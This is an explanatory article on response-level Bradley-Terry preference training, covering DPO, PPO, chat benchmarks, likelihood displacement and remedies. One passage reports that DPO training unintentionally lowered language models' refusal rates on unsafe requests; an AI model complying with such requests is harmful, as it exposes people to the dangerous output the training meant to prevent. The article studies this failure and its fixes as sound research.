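# Response-level Bradley-Terry preference training and its token-level and segment-level alternatives

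## The response-level comparison and how it trains a model

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text, collects judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better, and adjusts the model to write more answers like the better ones. The judgements come from people or from another language model. In the common methods, each judgement compares two complete answers, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s, turns it into a training signal.

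A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer can contain hundreds of them. One label on a pair of answers therefore has to guide many separate choices. Researchers have proposed comparing smaller units, such as sentences, reasoning steps or single tokens. Whether any of these is worth the extra effort depends partly on what response-level comparison already does.

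### One score per response

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. The developer samples two responses to a prompt x, and labellers mark which they prefer. The preferred response is written y_w and the rejected one y_l. Labellers may also rank a longer list. In OpenAI's version, they typically rank four to nine responses, and the ranking is then split into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

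R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Every item has a score, and the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. For two responses with scores r(x, y_w) and r(x, y_l),

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

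Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because the amount cancels in the difference.

Nobody observes the scores, so a developer has to fit them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model does this job. It is a language model whose usual output layer, which predicts the next token, gives way to a layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts its parameters φ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising

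$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the expectation is an average over the labelled pairs. The loss is near zero when the preferred response is far ahead and grows when the scores are in the wrong order.

The new layer produces a number at every token of the response. Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that standard training applies the loss only to the output at the final token and discards the others. The label records which response was preferred but not by how much, so slight and strong preferences enter the loss in the same way.

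### How DPO does without the reward model

The second half of RLHF trains the language model to score well on the reward model without straying far from where it started. Write π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

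The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and because without a penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rests on the fact that this problem has an exact solution on paper. The best model takes the reference's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

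$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Z(x) is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, far too many to compute. Fortunately it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so each reward contains the same β log Z(x), and the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The term cancels. What remains of each reward is β times a log-ratio. Put the model in training in place of the ideal one, call the result u_θ, and write the logarithm of the ratio as a difference:

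$$u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The DPO loss is then a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β times a log-ratio, which is the response's implicit reward. DPO trains no separate reward model and generates no text during training; it only computes probabilities for a fixed set of pairs. The substitution does not meaningfully restrict the choice of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any reward function equals some implicit reward of this form plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the two predict the same preferences.

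### From the response to its tokens

A language model assigns a probability to a whole response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Let s_t be the prompt plus all the tokens before position t, and y_t the token at position t. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

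Each term on the right is a token log-ratio, so DPO's score for a response is a sum of token scores. Because it is a sum and not an average, a longer response contributes more terms. DPO is a decomposed response-level model. It passes the two totals through a single logistic function, and the label applies to the whole pair, whereas a per-token Bradley-Terry model has a separate comparison probability at each position.

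A small example shows the arithmetic. A shop cuts the price of a 20-dollar shirt by 25 percent, and the prompt asks for the new price. The preferred answer is "25% of 20 is 5, so it costs 15". The rejected answer has the same words but ends in 25. Treat the price as one token and the last in each answer, set β to 0.1, and suppose that partway through training the log-ratio of "15" is +4 and that of "25" is −6. The trained model now gives "15" about 55 times the probability that the reference gave it, and "25" about one four-hundredth. All the earlier tokens are the same in both answers and follow the same text, so their log-ratios are equal and drop out of the difference. The margin between the two implicit rewards is

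$$0.1 \times \big(4 - (-6)\big) = 1.0,$$

and the modelled probability that the preferred answer wins is σ(1.0), or 0.73.

The next training step follows the gradient of the loss. For one pair with margin m, descending that gradient moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})\right].$$

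Here σ(−1.0) is 0.27, and multiplying by β gives a coefficient of about 0.027. Every token log-probability is multiplied by +0.027 in the preferred answer and by −0.027 in the rejected one, so "25%", "of" and "5" have the same multiplier as the price. Wang and colleagues derive the general result that DPO's coefficient is constant across all the tokens of a response.

In this pair, the +0.027 and −0.027 on each shared word cancel because they apply to the same token in the same context, so the net push is toward "15" and away from "25". The updates rarely cancel this neatly when the two answers are written independently. If the rejected answer had begun "A quarter of 20 is 5", that correct arithmetic would have received the same −0.027 as the wrong price, which can do harm.

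The coefficient does vary from pair to pair. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so the modelled probability is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.05. By the point in training shown in the example, the coefficient has fallen to 0.027. It would be 0.073 if the model ranked the two answers in the wrong order by the same margin. DPO therefore gives more weight to the pairs it has not yet fitted. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

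### Generation as a series of decisions

Many of the finer-grained methods borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, where an agent makes one decision after another and collects rewards. Five terms carry over to text:

- The state is s_t, the prompt plus everything written so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The value of a state is the total reward the model can expect from there on if it continues to write as it usually does.
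- The Q-value of a token is the total reward to expect if the model writes that particular token next and then continues as usual.
- The advantage of a token is its Q-value minus the value of the state, or how much better it is than the model's average choice at that point.

Suppose the model has written the shirt answer up to the price, and would write "15" next with probability 0.8 and "25" with probability 0.2. If the correct price, "15", earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the value of the state is 0.8. The Q-values of "15" and "25" are 1 and 0, so their advantages are +0.2 and −0.8.

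The original DPO derivation treats the entire response as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss by treating each token as a separate action. It gives each token a reward and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two responses' summed rewards. Each sum equals β times the sum of the token log-ratios, plus the value of the starting state. The starting state is the prompt, which both responses share, so its value cancels, as the normalising term did in the original derivation.

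### PPO in outline

RLHF with a separate reward model needs a reinforcement learning algorithm for its second half, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model gives the response one score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), only the last token receives that score, but every token, including the last, receives a penalty of β times its log-ratio against the reference model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, also uses one reward per response and a penalty per token.

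A second network, the value model, estimates the value of each partial response. Comparing those estimates with the rewards that follow gives an advantage for each token, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To limit the size of each step, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clip on the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability under the version of the model that wrote the response. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further out does not improve the training objective. Ivison and colleagues set the band at 0.8 to 1.2.

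Tokens in the same response can therefore receive different multipliers under PPO, even though the reward model supplies only one number. The differences come from the value model's estimates and the per-token penalty, not from labellers. PPO also takes a lot of memory and compute. The trained model, the reference, the reward model and the value model must all be held in memory, and in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, generating fresh responses took more than 95 percent of the training time.

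It is less clear whether PPO improves on DPO enough to justify the extra computation. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models with each method on five preference datasets and found PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average, with gains of 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning and a loss of 2.5 in truthfulness. In the original DPO experiments, DPO did better on summarisation, where GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. The later comparison is much broader, but it can't isolate the effect of granularity, because PPO differs from DPO both in assigning credit token by token and in learning from responses the model has just written.

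### Three chat benchmarks

Research on preference training often reports gains on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which all use a strong language model instead of a human judge.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and maths, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 marks each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the benchmark score is the mean. When GPT-4 instead chose between two answers, it agreed with human experts on 85 percent of the votes that were not ties, while humans agreed with each other on 81 percent. It did much worse at marking arithmetic. In a test on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference answer.

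AlpacaEval 2 measures a model's win rate against a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Both models answer 805 instructions, and for each one a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50 percent means parity with the baseline.

The judge favors long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's win rate rose from 22.9 percent when it was prompted to be concise to 64.3 percent when it was prompted to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and recomputing the average gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of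 how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9 and 51.6 percent. Across models, the correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction only accounts for length, so any preference the judge has for lists or a confident tone still affects the score.

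Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts that an automated filter drew from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. In the version described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a judge such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It compares each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. A Bradley-Terry model, here with one score per language model, turns the verdicts into a ranking by win rate against the baseline.

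For comparing two versions of a training loss, a benchmark's ability to distinguish similar models matters as much as its agreement with human judgments. Li and colleagues measured the share of pairs among twenty leading models from April 2024 whose 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. The share was 87.4 percent on Arena-Hard, 83.2 percent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and only 22.6 percent on MT-Bench, so a gain of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence that one loss is better than the other.

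## Recognising when response-level comparison is the problem

A preference label doesn't show which words made one answer better, and DPO treats all the words in an answer alike, which can cause the failures below. Several of them can be fixed while still comparing whole responses, so a developer should find out which failure is occurring before switching to a token-level or segment-level method.

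### Correct text in a rejected answer

In the 20-dollar shirt example, the rejected answer might give the wrong price first and then a true reason: "it costs 25, since 25% of 20 is 5". At the start of training, with β at 0.1, DPO multiplies the gradient of every token in that answer by −0.05, including the correct final "5".

Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 0.90 at that point and the wrong figure "4" a probability of 0.10. The adjustable parameters are the raw scores behind these two probabilities, and the learning rate is 10, which is unrealistically large but makes the change visible. The gradient of the log-probability of "5" is +0.1 for the score of "5" and −0.1 for the score of "4". Multiplying by −0.05 and by the learning rate lowers the score of "5" by 0.05 and raises the score of "4" by 0.05. The probability of "5" falls from 0.900 to 0.891, so the false statement "25%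 of 20 is 4" becomes more likely.

That change applies only to text that follows "it costs 25", and the model will rarely reach that point once it stops writing "25". The main risk is that a push against correct arithmetic in one answer can weaken it in others, because the network uses the same weights everywhere. The upward push on the preferred answer should offset much of this damage if that answer contains the same clause after the right price, but not if it is just "15 dollars".

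The most direct measurements of this spill-over come from reinforcement learning. Deng, Ren and colleagues studied GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). GRPO samples several answers to a question, marks each right or wrong, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the correct steps in a wrong answer take the same penalty as the mistake. They sampled eight answers per question from small models, made a single update, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. For many questions it barely rose, and for some it fell. When they removed the penalty on wrong answers, the gains were generally much larger. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format.

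One of their examples asks how many odd primes there are below 30. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. The tokens whose penalties most held back the correct answers included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which belong in a correct solution.

Removing the penalty altogether lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five maths tests from 41.1 percent with ordinary GRPO to 39.8 percent. When Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens that did most harm, the average rose to 41.9 percent. The same change added between 0.9 and 2.4 points in four other runs. The largest of these gains, with Qwen2.5-3B, came almost entirely from two tests with only 30 and 40 questions, and the model did worse on two of the three larger tests. The experiments give stronger evidence that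 the spill-over exists than that fixing it improves a model much.

Perhaps even the tokens within an actual error should not be penalised equally. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that once a model has begun a wrong phrase, the words that complete it often follow naturally. This is a reason to weight tokens unequally and penalise the start of the phrase most. Finding where the error starts is difficult, and an ordinary reward model helps little because its scores halfway through a response are often near chance.

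### Shared openings and repeated formatting

When the reason comes first, as in the original shirt example, the pushes on the shared words cancel. The same happens in any pair with a shared opening. If t₀ is the first position at which the two answers differ, the gradients before it are equal and opposite, and the DPO update keeps only the later terms:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t \ge t_0} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t}) - \sum_{t \ge t_0} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})\right].$$

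The cancellation protects a correct opening from the penalty on the rejected answer, but it also means that DPO does not directly reinforce the opening. If the model assigns a low probability to "5" in "25% of 20 is 5", training on this pair does not directly raise it.

The probability of the shared opening can still change, because updates for the later tokens change weights that also affect the opening. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs of answers that are identical up to their last token, in a simplified model where only the final layer learns. Both answers' log-probabilities include the log-probability of the opening. If the opening's log-probability changes by more than the last token's, both answers become more likely or both become less likely. This is more probable with a longer opening, because it has more tokens whose log-probabilities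 can shift.

The upward and downward pushes cancel exactly until the two answers first differ. After that, they only partly offset each other, because the same comma or closing phrase follows different text in each answer.

Meta's Llama 3 team encountered a version of this problem with the special tokens in its chat format, which mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. These tokens occur in both preferred and rejected responses, and the team suspected that the DPO loss was raising and lowering their probability at the same time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that including them in the loss could make the model repeat the ends of its answers or stop abruptly. The team therefore masked them in both responses, leaving their terms out of the sums. By the argument above, this can only affect tokens after the two responses diverge, such as the end-of-turn marker, because a header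 that opens both responses cancels exactly. The paper gives no figures for the effect of masking alone. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to frequent tokens in general.

Structured output is an extreme case of shared text. A model that extracts facts from a document may write them as JSON, which surrounds each value with braces, quotation marks and field names. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers two such tasks: PV-Miner, which labels messages between patients and clinicians, and SciERC, which extracts entities and relations from scientific texts. The preferred output was the correct set of records, and the rejected output was usually the same set with one plausible error, such as a wrong label or a missing record. Only 20.0 percent of the tokens in PV-Miner outputs, and 13.4 percent in SciERC outputs, carried a decision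 that counted towards the score.

Fodeh and colleagues describe two ways in which DPO fails here. In gradient dilution, most of the terms left after the first difference belong to punctuation and field names. In token erosion, a correct token becomes less likely while the total margin improves. Suppose the log-ratio of a correct label is −1, the log-ratios of the other tokens in the preferred output sum to +0.5, and those in the rejected output sum to −4. The margin is then −0.5 − (−4) = 3.5, an improvement even though the model has become less likely to write the correct label.

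Their remedy keeps DPO's single comparison and adds a likelihood term, or barrier, for preferred tokens about which the model is unsure:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t}), \qquad G = \{\,t : \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t}) < \tau\,\}.$$

The set G contains the positions where the correct token's probability is below a threshold τ, and the extra term is zero when G is empty. The reference settings were τ = 0.87 and λ = 0.5. Because the barrier depends only on the preferred output, it also applies to uncertain tokens in the opening that the two outputs share.

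The researchers trained six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and scored them with F1, which combines the share of correct records found with the share of reported records that are correct. With Llama-3.2-3B, F1 for relations on SciERC was 38.7 after supervised fine-tuning (plain training on correct outputs), 39.6 after DPO and 46.7 after TAB-PO. Across all models and measures, TAB-PO beat supervised fine-tuning by an average of 3.8 points on PV-Miner and 5.8 on SciERC. It also beat the best of six other preference losses in 39 of 42 comparisons.

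None of the baselines combined DPO with an ordinary likelihood term on every preferred token. That comparison matters because an ordinary term already concentrates on uncertain tokens, since the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as its probability approaches 1. In one ablation, lowering τ to 0.25 left few tokens under the barrier, which should have made the method behave much like DPO. But with Llama-3.2-3B, F1 for PV-Miner's main labels fell to 61.6, far below the DPO baseline's 74.8. Either a barrier on very few tokens does harm, or the runs differed in some other way. The results are good evidence for protecting uncertain correct tokens in structured output, but they don't show whether the protection has to select tokens individually.

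### Likelihood displacement

DPO training can make the preferred response as a whole less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred response drops from −20 to −25 and that of the rejected one from −21 to −40, the gap grows from 1 to 15 and the loss falls.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin et al. call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

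In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement and asked the model whether it agreed, and the answer was one token long. After a brief round of supervised training, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
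|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

When each answer is a single token, response-level and token-level comparisons are the same, so no finer unit could have prevented the displacement.

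Razin and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A language model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by comparing the hidden state with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, and this subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common. If the tokens are "No" and "Never", their shared negative meaning cancels, so the remaining direction may have little to do with negation and may even favour "Yes".

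For longer responses, they derived a score for how much displacement a pair is likely to cause, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Write h_{w,t} and h_{l,t} for the hidden states from which the model predicts token t of the preferred and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES}(x, y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_t h_{w,t},\; \sum_t h_{l,t} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_t h_{w,t} \Big\|^2 .$$

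The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. If the preferred states sum to (3, 1) and the rejected states to (2, 2), the score is 8 − 10 = −2. Doubling the rejected sum to (4, 4), as a longer response might, raises the score to 16 − 10 = 6. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden state freely and sets several varying coefficients to 1, so the score needed an empirical test.

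Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of model responses rated by GPT-4, by CHES score. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model they tested, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose in the lowest-scoring group and fell more in groups with higher scores. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) nor the similarity of the last hidden states predicted displacement. Length may account for part of CHES's success, though. The rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, because nearly all the inner products between hidden states are positive and a longer rejected response adds more of them to the score.

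Displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe requests when the same researchers trained them to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers per request, and refusals were always preferred to compliant answers. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals in over 70 percent of the pairs. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

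Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general chat training, since DPO improves models there. Displacement is riskier in maths. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few responses to a maths problem are correct, so displaced probability can easily end up on wrong ones.

Later work suggests other causes. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that a single gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. After a step on a whole dataset, the probability of many preferred responses fell, which they attribute partly to related meanings across different pairs. This may be consistent with the single-prompt falls in the table, which were the largest over a full training run and might not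 appear after one step. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes the problem to DPO's implicit reward not being normalised, which leaves the loss unable to account properly for responses outside the dataset.

Reinforcement learning has the problem too. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines models that look up answers with a search engine. In one case, two attempts differed only at the end, where the right one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the wrong one answered "North Queensland". GRPO penalised the whole wrong attempt, including everything it shared with the right one.

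### Remedies that keep one comparison per response

The simplest remedy is to add a likelihood term for the whole preferred response. The loss becomes DPO plus a small multiple of −log π_θ(y_w | x), which directly penalises the model when the preferred response becomes less likely and provides a training signal for openings that both responses share. Llama 3's developers used a coefficient of 0.2 to keep formatting stable and stop the preferred responses from losing probability. In the refusal experiments, such a term prevented the collapse.

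A related method, DPOP, adds a penalty only when the model being trained gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does. In a toy problem in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the probabilities of both responses went to zero under plain DPO. DPOP kept the preferred response's probability from falling but did not raise it. The ordinary likelihood term did raise it, as DPO is supposed to do.

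Filtering removes the troublesome pairs before training. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose more than with the likelihood term. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a milder filter that discards pairs with similar responses and keeps those whose preferred response labellers rated "better" or "significantly better".

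Discarding 85 percent or more of a dataset is practical only when new pairs are easy to get, and the discarded pairs may still be useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them in a planned order. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, its method, MixDPO, outperformed both DPOP and DPO with a likelihood term.

A third approach weakens the penalty on the rejected response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f slightly below 1:

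$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

With f = 0.9, shared openings no longer cancel, and each token before the first difference gets a net upward push equal to a tenth of the usual coefficient. More generally, Yang and colleagues show that lowering f helps the preferred response when the gradients of the two responses point in broadly the same direction, as they did for 71.4 percent of the UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3-8B. Lowering f also usually shrinks the margin between the responses. When f was raised to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

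The method clearly reduces displacement. With f = 0.95, perplexity on the preferred test responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 4.5 is equivalent to choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens each time. The evidence that the method improves answers is much weaker. Of the 16 settings tried on each model, seven beat DPO on MT-Bench with Llama 3-8B and three with Qwen 2-7B, and the differences were small for a benchmark that separates similar models poorly. The f = 0.95 setting did not beat DPO on either model. Restoring the probability of preferred responses therefore does not guarantee a better chat model.

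Another possibility is to change the penalty that keeps the model near the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance and proves a condition that any of them must meet to resist displacement. Meeting the condition does not guarantee resistance, and most of the paper's experiments use one model and one dataset.

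If a developer finds displacement, adding a likelihood term is a sensible first test because it takes a few lines of code and no new labels. Comparing tokens or segments is easier to justify when correct passages in rejected answers keep losing probability. Filtering does not identify those passages, and DPO-Shift reduces the penalty on them and on the mistakes by the same factor.

### Ties and circular preferences

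Some problems come from the Bradley-Terry model itself, and dividing responses into smaller pieces doesn't remove them. For example, the basic model has no outcome for a tie. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair from UltraFeedback in which two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain the same facts and have the same GPT-4 score of 8.5. Yet the dataset marks one as preferred, so DPO trains the model to favour it over the other.

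Their solution requires a lead of more than α before one response counts as the winner. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the probabilities are

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta - \alpha) - \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha).$$

With α = 0.5 and equal scores, each response wins with probability 0.38 and they tie with probability 0.24. Training on a tied pair moves the two scores closer together. Guo and colleagues report that this version predicted preferences better than DPO with both Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B.

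Ties are more common when the units compared are smaller. Two answers may differ clearly in overall quality but still contain many equally good clauses, such as "25% of 20 is 5" and "a quarter of 20 is 5". A method that requires a winner for each pair of clauses will label these ties arbitrarily.

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. One score per answer cannot reproduce this, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Writing each score as a sum over tokens does not fix this, because the sum is still one number per answer.

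### What to log during training

Most of these problems do not show up in the loss or the margin. The following measurements help tell them apart. Those that track probabilities are worth taking on held-out pairs as well as training pairs.

- The average log-probability of preferred and rejected responses, as separate curves. In a DPO run that *ACPO* (2026) reports for a model that handles images and text, the preferred implicit reward fell to about +2 and the rejected one to −25. The margin of 27 looked healthy. A reward of +2 still means that the preferred response is more likely than under the reference model, so the warning sign was the decline from an earlier peak.
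- The log-ratios of decisive tokens, such as labels and final answers, apart from those of formatting. If they fall while the margin grows, correct tokens are eroding.
- The position of the first difference in each pair. When it comes late, most of the response has no direct signal.
- The log-probability of correct passages from rejected answers, measured after correct text. A steady fall here is the best reason to try a finer unit.
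- The length-adjusted CHES score and the difference in length for each pair, plotted against the change in the preferred log-probability. If a small group of pairs accounts for most of the fall, filtering may be enough.
- Fresh answers from each checkpoint, with their accuracy, refusal rate, repeated endings and abrupt stops. These show where the displaced probability has gone.
- The share of pairs that labellers consider tied or disagree about. A high share calls for better labels or a model that allows ties.

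## What response-level labels can reveal about tokens

Labels on sentences, steps or tokens cost more than labels on whole responses, so it helps to know how much response-level labels reveal about a response's parts. With enough data, they determine how much probability each token should gain or lose, and under some conditions they can train a model almost as well as step labels would. They can't establish the reward of any single token, however many labels a developer collects.

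### Many token rewards fit the same labels

Suppose a preferred response has three tokens, and the labeller's preferences could be described by token rewards of either 3, 0 and −1 or 0, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 2. If the rejected response has a total of 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives the preferred response a σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73 chance of winning with either set. The sets differ on whether the first token is excellent and whether the last one is a mistake, but repeating the comparison a thousand times would not help anyone choose between them.

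Comparing other pairs doesn't settle the matter either. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each prefix (the prompt plus the response so far) and zero to every finished response. Now add to each token's reward the change in Φ that the token causes:

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Summed over a response, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_t r'(s_t, y_t) = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t) - \Phi(x).$$

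The total reward of every response to the prompt x shifts by the same amount, so no preference probability changes. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. In the example, a potential of 0 at the prompt, −3 after the first token, −2 after the second and 0 at the end turns the rewards 3, 0 and −1 into 0, 1 and 1.

The converse also holds for text. If two token-reward functions predict the same probability for every pair of responses to a prompt, their totals can differ only by a constant. Summing the difference between the two functions' rewards over the tokens written so far, then subtracting that constant, gives a potential that converts one function into the other. This potential is well defined because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix. Even unlimited response-level comparisons therefore leave one number undetermined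 for every unfinished prefix. This assumes that preferences depend on the sum of the token rewards and that every response has some chance of appearing in a pair. With a finite dataset, the ambiguity is larger.

Shaping changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so the RLHF objective keeps the same solution. The ambiguity in token rewards matters when a developer uses them to judge which passages are good or bad, or to weight tokens in a loss. Shaping can also affect how quickly reinforcement learning finds the solution.

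Choosing pairs carefully reduces the ambiguity. If one answer reads "it costs 15, since 25% of 20 is 5" and the other "it costs 25, since 25% of 20 is 5", the shared opening cancels out, and the label depends only on the price and what follows it. But the label still doesn't show how much of the preference is due to the wrong price and how much to the explanation, which is true but no longer supports the price.

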